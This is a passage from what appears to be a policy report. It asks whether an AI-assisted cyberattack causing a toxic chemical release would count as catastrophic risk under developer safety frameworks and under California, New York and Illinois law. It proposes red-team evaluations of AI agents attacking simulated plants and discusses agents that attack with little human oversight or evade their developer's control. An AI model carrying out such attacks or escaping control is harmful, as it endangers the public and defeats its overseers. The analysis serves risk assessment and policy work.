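Suppose the unaided agents succeeded in 2 percent of runs. If network access raised this to 4 percent and the engineer's notes raised it to 40 percent, process knowledge would be the main obstacle, and ordinary cyber tests would not measure it. If the figures were reversed, hacking would be the main obstacle, and ordinary cyber tests would measure the more important skill. If neither form of help made much difference alone but both together did, developers would need to test the whole attack.

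The experiment should include at least one model that is strong in process engineering and weak at hacking, and ideally another with the opposite profile. The leading general models tend to be good at both, so a comparison limited to them could not separate the two abilities. Testers should turn off the safeguards or record refusals separately, so that they do not count refusals as inability. They should also allow enough tokens to show whether using more still improves performance.

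Tests of autonomous agents cover only part of the threat, because people could also use a model to help them carry out an attack. AISI did not measure how much the Astra models could help a human attacker. An exercise using the same fictional plant could compare human teams with and without a model, with hackers in some teams and process engineers in others. If the model helped the engineers break in but did little to improve the hackers' understanding of the plant, safeguards against hacking would address most of the added danger.

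Later rounds could add operators who notice strange readings and security staff who respond to alarms. AISI has said it is developing ranges with active defences, and it plans to start tests of Zero Energy from both outside and inside the network. It has not announced the same plan for Cooling Tower, but the method would be easy to apply there.

The simulator would be harder to get right. An attacker tries to push a process beyond its normal limits, where a simplified model may be least accurate. An agent could then succeed by exploiting an error in the simulation, or fail because the simulation left out a real hazard. Process safety engineers would have to check whether each successful attack could cause the same failure in real equipment.

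PLCBench suggests that a smaller version is practical. Its 240 runs took a total of 118 hours on four controllers, and the researchers simulated the process to avoid damaging equipment. They plan to release their evaluation methods and results but withhold working attack scripts, the exact commands that succeeded and complete records of attacks on the real controllers. Researchers testing for a chemical release would need to withhold at least as much, because a detailed record of a successful run could show an attacker how to proceed.

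## Whether the possible harm is large enough to count

Even if an industrial test showed that a model could help cause a toxic release, a developer might leave the release out of its framework because it would kill too few people. Frontier frameworks cover only severe risks, and developers set very different thresholds for severity. The hypothetical release, with 80 deaths, 300 serious injuries and $600 million of damage, exceeds some of these thresholds and falls far short of others.

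### How developers define severe harm

OpenAI has two thresholds for how large a harm must be. Under its Preparedness Framework, harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI set this threshold high so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and says its safeguards also address many lesser harms. Its Frontier Governance Framework, written to meet legal duties, covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of property damage or losses, in a single incident. OpenAI acknowledges that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently.

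The lower figures follow California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, also known as SB 53, but OpenAI's version omits part of the law. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) quotes the legal definition in full, and it counts serious injuries as well as deaths. A release that killed 20 people and seriously injured 300 would therefore meet the law's casualty figure but not OpenAI's. A bill analysis by the California State Assembly also mentions only deaths, so OpenAI was probably summarising loosely and not trying to narrow its duties. (The law also sets conditions on what the model did, so a release can exceed these figures and still fall outside it.)

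xAI has changed its definition twice in less than a year. In August 2025, xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) focused on requests that created a foreseeable risk of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. The same figures applied to weapons of mass destruction and to cyberterrorist attacks on critical infrastructure, so the choice of category would not have changed the bar for a chemical release. In December the company adopted California's definition. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), in force since 30 June, describes its risk domains and its rules for accepting risk without giving a casualty or dollar figure.

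Google distinguishes "severe" harm from "significant" harm but gives no number for either, so an outsider cannot tell whether 80 deaths would count as severe or reach only the lower, tracked level. That lower level exists for CBRN but not for cyber.

Anthropic sets the highest threshold, though it does not give a number. Version 3.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses "catastrophic" for the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems, and deliberately does not adopt a legal definition. Anthropic meets California's requirements through a separate compliance framework, which has tiers for cyber and CBRN capabilities. Yet its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a proposal for new legislation published in June, recommended a definition in line with California's. The two positions are compatible, since a company can reserve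 its own main policy for global disasters and still think the law should cover smaller ones.

Meta's outcome thresholds had no figures either. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), Meta described each catastrophic outcome with one or two threat scenarios and withheld details of how an attacker would carry them out. Under this approach, a higher death toll would make no difference unless the release matched a listed outcome.

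### Scoring two releases

Bhopal is the obvious test of whether the size of a release changes the verdict. In December 1984, about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate escaped from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. The official immediate death toll was 2,259, and later estimates are much higher. In 2006 the Indian authorities put the number of severe and permanently disabling injuries at about 3,900.

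The table considers only the amount of harm and assumes that the developer accepts the release as the right kind of event.

| Definition | Hypothetical release | Release on the scale of Bhopal |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | No: 380 people dead or seriously injured | Yes |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Yes: more than 50 deaths | Yes |
| California law, figures only | Yes: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries | Yes |
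| xAI, August 2025 (since replaced) | No: fewer than 100 deaths | Yes |
| xAI, June 2026 | No figure to apply | No figure, but probably yes |
| Google | Unclear: perhaps significant but not severe | Almost certainly severe |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.1 | No | Probably not: a terrible disaster, but a local one |

The dollar figures hardly affect the result. A toxic gas release can kill many people without destroying much property. Union Carbide, the American parent company of the plant's operator, settled India's claims over Bhopal for $470 million in 1989, less than the damage in the hypothetical case. Compensation is a poor measure of loss, but a developer that looked mainly at financial damage could rank the smaller, hypothetical release above Bhopal.

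How a definition groups incidents can matter more. California counts casualties from a single incident, so two attacks that each killed 40 people and injured nobody would both fall below its threshold. OpenAI sets a higher threshold but does not say that the harm must come from a single incident. Six releases like the hypothetical one would kill or seriously injure 2,280 people, which counts as thousands. A model that helped many attackers could therefore cause severe harm in OpenAI's sense even if no single attack did.

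OpenAI also applies its higher bar to a whole area of capability. To track an area, it requires a plausible threat model that would create severe harm, and the area must meet four other conditions. A category for industrial sabotage might score as follows:

- **Plausible:** Yes. Triton shows most of a route to the harm, although nobody has completed it.
- **Measurable:** Partly. Tests such as PLCBench measure control of a simple process, but not the defeat of a plant's separate protections.
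- **Severe:** Yes, if the threat model includes a site where a release could resemble Bhopal.
- **Net new:** Probably. A state might have managed such an attack with the tools of 2021, but OpenAI's test also considers who could do it and at what cost.
- **Immediate or irreversible:** Yes, because people would die before anyone could put the damage right.

The hypothetical release is thus too small to count as severe harm in OpenAI's main framework, but this kind of attack could qualify for tracking. Measurement is a bigger obstacle to tracking than severity. This assessment could change because OpenAI is rewriting the framework, and The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that much of it dates from 2023.

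A developer may not test for a harm even if it is severe enough to meet the developer's definition of catastrophic risk. In December 2025, xAI defined catastrophic risk by California's figures, but to judge a model safe to release, it required the model to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. The steps xAI restricted included acquiring pathogens and making the chemical weapons that international law controls most tightly. A model could pass that test and still explain how to make an ordinary chemical plant fail. For cyberattacks on infrastructure, xAI relied on its basic refusal policy, because outside tests had found its models less capable than a human professional.

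### What past attacks on industrial controls did

Apart from Stuxnet and Triton, the best-documented attacks on industrial sites were far less harmful than the hypothetical release.

| Attack | Known physical effect |
|---|---|
| Maroochy, Australia, 2000 | About 800,000 litres of raw sewage spilled into parks, waterways and the grounds of a hotel |
| German steel mill, disclosed in 2014 | Operators could not shut down a blast furnace properly, which caused massive damage |
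| Ukraine, December 2015 | About 225,000 customers lost power, for up to six hours |
| Kyiv, December 2016 | Part of the city lost power for about an hour |
| Lviv, Ukraine, January 2024 | More than 600 apartment buildings lost heating for about two days in freezing weather |
| Poland, December 2025 | Attackers damaged control equipment at about 30 wind and solar farms, but power and heat supplies continued |

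The Maroochy attacker had worked for the contractor that installed the sewage system's controls. He used a radio and a computer to send commands to pumping stations at least 46 times. Marine life died and the smell was unbearable for residents, but no one seems to have been seriously hurt. His case shows that attackers other than states can cause physical effects, although few outsiders would have had his knowledge of the system.

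Less is known about the attack on the German steel mill, which the country's information security agency disclosed without naming the company or giving the cost of the damage. The agency said the attackers knew a lot about industrial controls and production processes as well as hacking. It is unclear whether they meant to damage the furnace.

The 2016 blackout in Kyiv may have been shorter than the several hours CSET gives, since the usual figure is a little over an hour.

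In Poland, the attackers also broke into a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. The attackers failed to interrupt the heat supply, according to Poland's national computer emergency team. The wind and solar farms lost contact with the grid operator but kept generating electricity. The attack came in winter, so it could have been much more dangerous if it had succeeded.

No public investigation appears to have firmly attributed a death to an attack on industrial controls. The closest cases involve office IT at hospitals. In 2025, a London hospital trust said that a ransomware attack on its blood-testing provider had contributed to a patient's death by causing a long wait for a test result. Tampering with transport controls has caused injuries. In 2008, a 14-year-old boy in Łódź, Poland, reportedly converted a television remote control to switch tram points, and 12 people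 were hurt when trams derailed.

No deaths have been confirmed, partly because indirect deaths are hard to trace to an attack. Doctors can link the victims of a gas cloud to the event, but someone who dies of cold during a heating outage may be recorded as an ordinary winter death. Investigators of the Ukrainian attacks looked mainly at malware and equipment, so the attacks may have indirectly caused deaths that no one connected to them.

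The record is also too short to show that such attacks are rarely lethal. Counting Stuxnet and Triton, there are eight attacks here without a confirmed death. If each had a 31 percent chance of killing someone, there would still be about a 5 percent chance of no deaths in all eight (0.69⁸ ≈ 0.05), so the record alone cannot rule out a fairly high risk per attack. These attacks were not a random sample of what attackers might do, either. Only Triton is known to have reached the safety controls of a plant handling dangerous chemicals, and attacks on power grids are a poor guide to what would happen if an attacker released a toxic gas.

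### Chemical accidents and worst-case estimates

Accidents are a better guide to the harm a chemical release can do once a plant's protection fails. In 1992 an ammonia tank burst at a peanut-processing plant in Dakar, Senegal, and killed 129 people. In 2003 a gas well near Chongqing in China blew out and released hydrogen sulphide, which killed 243. The 80 deaths in the hypothetical case would be high for a toxic release but not unprecedented. Bhopal is the only such industrial release known to have killed thousands.

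Many large releases kill far fewer people. When two trains collided at Graniteville, South Carolina, in 2005, about 60 tons of chlorine escaped. Nine people died and at least 250 needed treatment. The crash happened in the middle of the night in a small town. The same amount of gas could have done much more harm in a crowded city.

Official worst-case estimates give much larger numbers, but they count everyone living within range of a toxic cloud, not the people it would harm. The US Environmental Protection Agency requires sites with large amounts of listed chemicals to estimate how far a toxic cloud could travel if they lost the contents of their largest vessel. For a toxic gas, the site must assume that everything escapes within 10 minutes, in weather that disperses the gas slowly. It cannot assume that alarms, automatic shutdowns or other active safeguards will work. The US Government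 Accountability Office reported in 2003 that at 123 sites, more than a million people lived within range of the worst-case release.

The estimate of a million people counts everyone in a circle around the site, although the wind would carry the gas in one direction, so it is not a forecast of casualties. At the edge of the circle, most people could breathe the gas for up to an hour without serious lasting harm. If the cloud covered one-twelfth of a circle in which a million people were evenly spread, it would reach about 83,000 of them. If one in 1,000 of those people died, the toll would be about 83, close to the hypothetical case, while a death rate of one in 40 would bring it to about 2,080, enough to meet OpenAI's higher bar.

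In a scenario the US government prepared in the 2000s for emergency exercises, terrorists blow up a chlorine tank at an industrial site, and 17,500 people die. Planners choose such scenarios to strain the emergency services, so this figure is close to an upper limit. Judging by Graniteville, a typical chlorine release would probably be much less deadly. Unlike a bomber, a cyberattacker would also have to defeat the plant's controls, and might release the gas more slowly by opening a valve.

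These comparisons suggest that a cyberattack could cause harm above California's thresholds at some sites and above OpenAI's higher threshold at a few. Averages from past accidents may understate the danger because an attacker can choose a site near a large population and wait until the wind blows toward it. But the attacker must also be able to reach the site's controls and defeat its remaining protections, and the sites where this is possible may not be the ones with the most people nearby.

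### Two explanations for the low toll

The known toll is surprisingly low, given that attackers have been able to reach industrial controls for more than 25 years. This may be because severe physical effects are hard to produce, or because the states most capable of producing them have chosen not to.

In several attacks, the attackers seem to have wanted more than they got, which supports the first explanation. CSET notes that the malware used in Kyiv in 2016 failed to disrupt protection features built into the grid. Havex, malware that collected information about industrial networks, was reportedly discovered in 2014 after it accidentally triggered an emergency shutdown at a plant. Triton's developers made a similar mistake, and the attack in Poland failed to cut off the heat. These groups had time and skill, but small errors or existing defences stopped them.

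CSET gives further reasons to expect such failures. An attacker must combine hacking with engineering and also keep the operators from responding in time. Some attackers spent as long as seven months inside a network before acting, and a long stay gives defenders more time to notice them.

Stuxnet's pressure attack, which stopped short of mass failure, is the clearest evidence of restraint, though the attackers may have held back only to stay hidden. In 2022, a hacking group called Predatory Sparrow claimed responsibility for an attack on an Iranian steelworks and said it had taken care to protect innocent people. Video showed molten metal spilling and starting a fire, but workers appear to leave the area before the spill, which is consistent with the group's account.

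States also seem to hold access that they have not used. In February 2024, US agencies warned that the Chinese state group Volt Typhoon had entered the networks of American infrastructure companies so that it could disrupt their operations in a crisis. It had been in some of the networks for at least five years. This suggests that a state may be waiting for a war to use its access. The agencies found the group mainly in office networks, so their warning doesn't show that it could cause a lethal failure.

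Restraint is a less plausible explanation in the war in Ukraine. Russia has bombed Ukrainian power stations since 2022, so it had little reason to avoid physical damage when it used malware against the same grid. Yet no known cyberattack there has done damage comparable to the missile strikes. One possible reason is that missiles are quicker and more reliable, so Russia did not need to try very hard with malware. Even so, the lack of comparable damage is easier to explain if severe effects are difficult to cause through a computer.

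Difficulty explains most of the recorded cases better than restraint does, since restraint does not explain why attackers' tools failed. This explanation is less convincing for the most capable states, which may have abilities they have never revealed. The German steel mill attack shows that attackers can sometimes do serious damage, and the 2016 blackout shows that they can cut off power without fully understanding a grid. The difficulty seems greatest when an attacker wants to cause lasting or lethal damage and has to get past protections designed to prevent it.

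### Evidence that would separate them

Recovered malware can reveal what an attacker intended. Code that checks for dangerous conditions and then stops, as Stuxnet's did, suggests that the attacker was holding back, while code that tries to disable protection but fails because of a mistake suggests that the attacker found the attack difficult. Investigators would learn most from the files that determine what happens to the industrial process, such as the replacement safety logic that Dragos never obtained in the Triton case. Companies that do not want to publish such files could still share them with investigators in confidence.

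Attempts by people with no reason for restraint would be even more informative. If terrorists or states at war repeatedly reached the controls of hazardous plants but failed to cause a release, the likely reason would be that causing one is difficult. If they succeeded soon after gaining access, restraint would explain more of the earlier record. Rather than wait for such attacks, researchers could have skilled human teams attack the kind of fictional plant proposed for testing AI agents. If most teams failed to cause a release even with plenty of time and expert help, that would support difficulty as the explanation.

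### How AI would matter under each explanation

If severe effects are hard to produce, AI could increase the harm by making skilled attackers less likely to fail. In 2020, before the current generation of language models, CSET predicted that advanced groups could train a model on a plant's records and rehearse the attack, but that less sophisticated attackers would gain little. It therefore recommended better protection for the data historian, the database that stores a plant's sensor readings and commands. Its prediction about less skilled attackers now looks too optimistic, because general models can explain a controller's manual or run much of an attack themselves. If this explanation is right, developers should test how much a model helps experts with the plant's process and protection, as well as how much it helps novices.

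If restraint has kept the toll low, AI would add less to what capable states can already do. The greater danger would be that it gives a similar ability to people who lack those states' reasons for holding back. A state may fear retaliation, while a terrorist group may welcome the publicity and a disgruntled employee may not care what happens afterwards. Developers would then need to test whether a model could guide a person with limited skills through the whole attack. The toll could also rise suddenly without any advance in AI if a war changed what a state was willing to do.

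Which explanation is right matters to Google because it may consider the historical incidence and severity of related events when deciding whether a model's safeguards are adequate. If the toll has been low because severe effects are hard to produce, that is some reason for confidence, provided the model does not remove the difficulty. If it has been low because capable states have been holding back, it is much weaker evidence, since their restraint is a poor guide to what new attackers would do with the same ability.

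## Whether state AI laws cover an attack directed by a person

The hypothetical release kills and injures enough people to exceed California's casualty threshold for catastrophic risk, but the law also sets conditions on what the AI model did. New York and Illinois have since adopted the same conditions, which fit an AI agent that attacks a plant by itself much better than a person who attacks it with a model's help.

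### The three clauses of California's definition

The law is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually known as SB 53, which the governor approved on 29 September 2025. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of three things:

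- **Weapon clause:** it provides "expert-level assistance in the creation or release" of a CBRN weapon.
- **Oversight clause:** it acts "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", and its conduct is either a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- **Control clause:** it evades the control of its developer or user.

Under the enacted text, an incident that reaches the casualty figure counts only if the model also meets one of these three clauses, however many people die. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the casualty figure as a fourth item beside the three, as though a high enough death toll would be sufficient.

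### Whether the plant's gas is a weapon

A model that worked out which dangerous failure only the safety instrumented system (SIS) could prevent would probably be giving expert-level assistance. The weapon clause covers such help whether the recipient is a novice, a skilled hacker or a process engineer. But the help must contribute to creating or releasing a weapon. The attacker creates nothing and releases somebody else's industrial chemical.

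SB 53 doesn't define "weapon" or "release". On a narrow reading, a weapon has to exist before anyone can release it, and a tank of industrial gas isn't a weapon before the attack. The legislature also used only the word "weapon", whereas the EU's definition includes "weapons or materials".

On a broad reading, the gas becomes a weapon when someone uses it to poison people, which is how the Chemical Weapons Convention treats chlorine. Because the clause covers "release," it can also apply to someone who did not make the weapon. Courts must construe SB 53 liberally to achieve its purposes, and the legislature's findings list AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks among its concerns.

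The broad reading is reasonable for a deliberate poisoning, and a cautious developer should plan on that basis. It is much less convincing when an attacker who wants a ransom releases the gas by mistake. It doesn't cover an attack that drowns 80 people by opening a dam's gates, or one that kills them in an ordinary explosion, because neither involves a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon on any reading.

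SB 53 also excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. Textbooks explain in general terms how a reactor overheats, so a developer could argue that the exclusion covers similar answers from its model. The developer could not easily make that argument about an analysis of one plant's drawings, because no textbook contains such an analysis.

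### The condition of no meaningful human oversight

The hypothetical attacker directs the attack himself, so the oversight clause probably doesn't apply. The clause's oversight condition comes before both the cyberattack and the listed crimes and governs both. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's summary, reads the clause the same way.

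The law's wording gives little support to the objection that lawmakers meant "oversight" to cover only people trying to prevent harm, and not a criminal supervising an attack. The control clause specifies the developer or user, but the oversight clause refers only to a human, and "intervention" accurately describes what an attacker does when he corrects an agent's mistakes. The instruction to construe the law liberally doesn't strengthen the objection much either. A court can use that instruction to choose the wider meaning of an undefined word like "weapon", but here it would have to disregard an express condition.

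An agent that attacks the plant without human involvement clearly meets the clause. The difficult cases are those in which a person plays a small part.

| How the attack happens | Weapon clause | Oversight clause |
|---|---|---|
| An insider gets engineering advice and does the rest by hand | Only on the broad reading, and only if the advice goes beyond public information | No |
| A person directs an agent step by step | Only on the broad reading | No |
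| A person sets the goal and leaves the agent to carry it out | Only on the broad reading | Probably |
| An agent attacks without anyone having asked it to | Probably not, since it assists nobody | Yes; the control clause may apply too |

SB 53 doesn't specify how much supervision is "meaningful". GPT-6.2 Astra's runs against AISI's simulated company network typically took about 15 hours. An attacker who started a similar run against a chemical plant and came back the next morning would have supervised very little of it. If the attacker had spent the night guiding the agent past dead ends, as Forescout's researchers had to do with Claude, deaths from the same attack would fall outside the clause.

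The clause will therefore cover more attacks as agents need less guidance, but not attacks by groups that prefer to keep control. The people behind Triton spent a long time preparing an attack on one safety system, and a group like that would probably not leave the final stage to an unsupervised agent.

The gap is narrower than it appears in the table because developers have to assess risks before an attack happens, when nobody knows how closely an attacker will supervise the model. If a model could plausibly attack a plant on its own and kill more than 50 people, the developer must treat that as a catastrophic risk. A good assessment of that risk would measure many abilities that would also help a human attacker, but it might not measure how much the model helps someone who only wants engineering advice.

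### From SB 1047 to three matching laws

California's earlier bill, SB 1047, had a separate clause for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The clause covered a model that gave precise instructions for such an attack as well as one that carried it out, so it applied whether or not a person directed the attack. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. The Center for AI Safety's *California’s SB 53 Passes the Legislature* calls SB 53 a "weaker sequel".

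It is unclear why SB 53 dropped the infrastructure wording in SB 1047. SB 1047 dealt with crimes by loosely supervised models in a separate clause, and SB 53 in effect moves cyberattacks into that clause, so the oversight condition applies to them too. Lawmakers may have wanted to exclude attacks directed by people, or may have shortened the definition without considering the effect. If the exclusion was deliberate, they might have thought a clause about any help with hacking was too broad, since people use AI for hacking far more often than for making nerve agents. This would be a weak reason, because the casualty and damage thresholds already exclude ordinary hacking.

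The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the original RAISE Act, did not mention infrastructure either. Its weapon clause covered the "creation or use" of a weapon, and "use" describes the attack on the plant a little better than "release" does. A second clause covered conduct by a model acting without meaningful human intervention, if that conduct would be a serious crime or "aiding and abetting" one. A prosecutor might have argued that a model aids and abets a saboteur by answering his questions, but the developer would have replied that his questions were themselves human intervention.

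Under the original act, harm inflicted by "an intervening human actor" counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, the person's conduct was a foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or mitigated the harm. The drafters evidently expected some of the harm to come from people misusing a model. The act also prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

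None of this wording remains in the final law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, she objected that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity". Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that she had opened negotiations with a text nearly identical to SB 53, and that legislators won back a few stronger provisions. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The final definition, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026), has the same three clauses as California's and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

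Illinois followed in July with SB 315, now the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls its definition of catastrophic risk "virtually identical" to those in the other two laws. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that the resemblance was deliberate, because lawmakers, at the urging of industry lobbyists, wanted to establish a "de facto" national standard. A common definition saves developers from complying with several different ones, but it also means that an attack on a dam directed by a person falls outside all three laws.

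The states differ more in how they enforce the definition and who can propose changes to it.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty for a large developer | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
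| Yearly independent audit | Not required | Not required | From 2028 |
| Official review of the definitions | Yearly, but not of "catastrophic risk" | Yearly report from 2028, which may recommend any change | Yearly report from 2029, which may recommend any change |

California's Department of Technology must advise each year on whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but it has no such duty for the definition that leaves out an attack directed by a person. New York's Department of Financial Services has broad power to make rules, so it might be able to clarify that "weapon" includes an industrial chemical. It would have more difficulty removing the condition about human oversight, which is in the statute. The Illinois audits would not necessarily expose the problem, because the auditor checks whether a developer has complied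 with the law, and a developer can comply without considering a harm that the law does not cover.

### What a developer need not do if the harm falls outside

If the narrow reading of "weapon" is right, SB 53 does not require a developer to plan for a person directing an attack on a plant. A large developer must publish a framework that describes its thresholds, safeguards and use of outside assessors, but only for catastrophic risks. The same limit applies to the risk assessments it must summarise when it releases a model, and to the summaries it sends the state about risks from using models internally. The developer would still have to publish basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses and any general restrictions on its use.

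The effect on incident reporting is harder to defend. A developer must report harm that results from a catastrophic risk. If the plant attack does not count as one, the developer might learn that its model had guided the attacker and have no duty to tell California, even after 80 deaths. A separate duty gives developers 24 hours to warn the authorities of an imminent danger to life, but it also applies only to incidents that meet the law's definition.

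Unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and loss of control of a model are also reportable whenever they cause death or injury. The developer would therefore have to report the release if the attacker had used a stolen copy of the model, but perhaps not if he had used an ordinary paid account, even with the same victims and the same contribution from the model. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* and the Illinois act define reportable incidents the same way.

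SB 53's staff protections have a similar limit. They cover safety staff who report either a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public resulting from a catastrophic risk. An employee whose only concern was that a model could help a human saboteur might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in force.

In all three states, these duties add to those under other laws. The attacker could still face ordinary criminal charges, and the plant's owner would still have to follow chemical safety rules. For a developer that has signed the EU's Code of Practice, the Code's reporting rules may be the closest substitute, since they cover deaths in which a model was involved, whoever directed the attack.

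### Developers that go beyond the law

A developer may also choose to cover more than the law requires. OpenAI's High level for cybersecurity, for example, includes models that remove bottlenecks for human attackers, even if the models don't act alone. The state laws can make some voluntary commitments enforceable, because a large developer can face a penalty for violating its own published framework. If such a developer promised in its framework to test its models on attacks against chemical plants, California's attorney general could try to enforce that promise.

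However, SB 53 defines a framework as a set of protocols for managing catastrophic risks, so the company might argue that a promise about any other risk was never legally part of its framework. A promise would be harder to enforce and easier to withdraw if it appeared only in a company's own policy and not in the document the company wrote to meet its legal duties.

The three laws apply only to general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and the strictest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The hypothetical software company with a specialised model for chemical engineers would probably meet none of these criteria, so the laws probably wouldn't cover it even if its model acted alone. California's legislature recognised in its findings that models from smaller companies might one day pose catastrophic risks and that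 it might then need to legislate further.

A short amendment would be enough for the large general models. Lawmakers could add a clause covering a model that gives expert-level assistance with a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, whether or not a person directs the attack. The casualty and damage thresholds would remain, so help with minor hacking would not count as a catastrophic risk. The clause would not cover an insider who turned valves by hand after getting advice from a model, unless lawmakers extended it to sabotage by any method. The main political drawback is that the first state to adopt the amendment would break the uniformity that industry lobbyists had sought.

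### Federal law

Congress had not replaced the state definitions by July 2026. WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026) reports that when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois act on 6 July, he said Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but had so far been unwilling. In May, President Trump raised the possibility of a second executive order on AI, according to CNHI.

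SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, so Congress could widen or narrow the gap. A federal law that blocked the state acts without replacing them would remove even the duty to assess agents that attack on their own. One that defined incidents by the deaths and injuries they cause would cover the release at the plant, however closely the attacker supervised the model.

A federal reporting rule could also help without preempting state law. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal rule that is at least as strict as the state's, and developers may then choose to follow it instead. A developer that does so violates California law if it fails to meet the federal rule. If the designated rule covered every death that a model materially contributed to, a developer following it would have to report the release at the plant, even though California's own definition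 might not include it.
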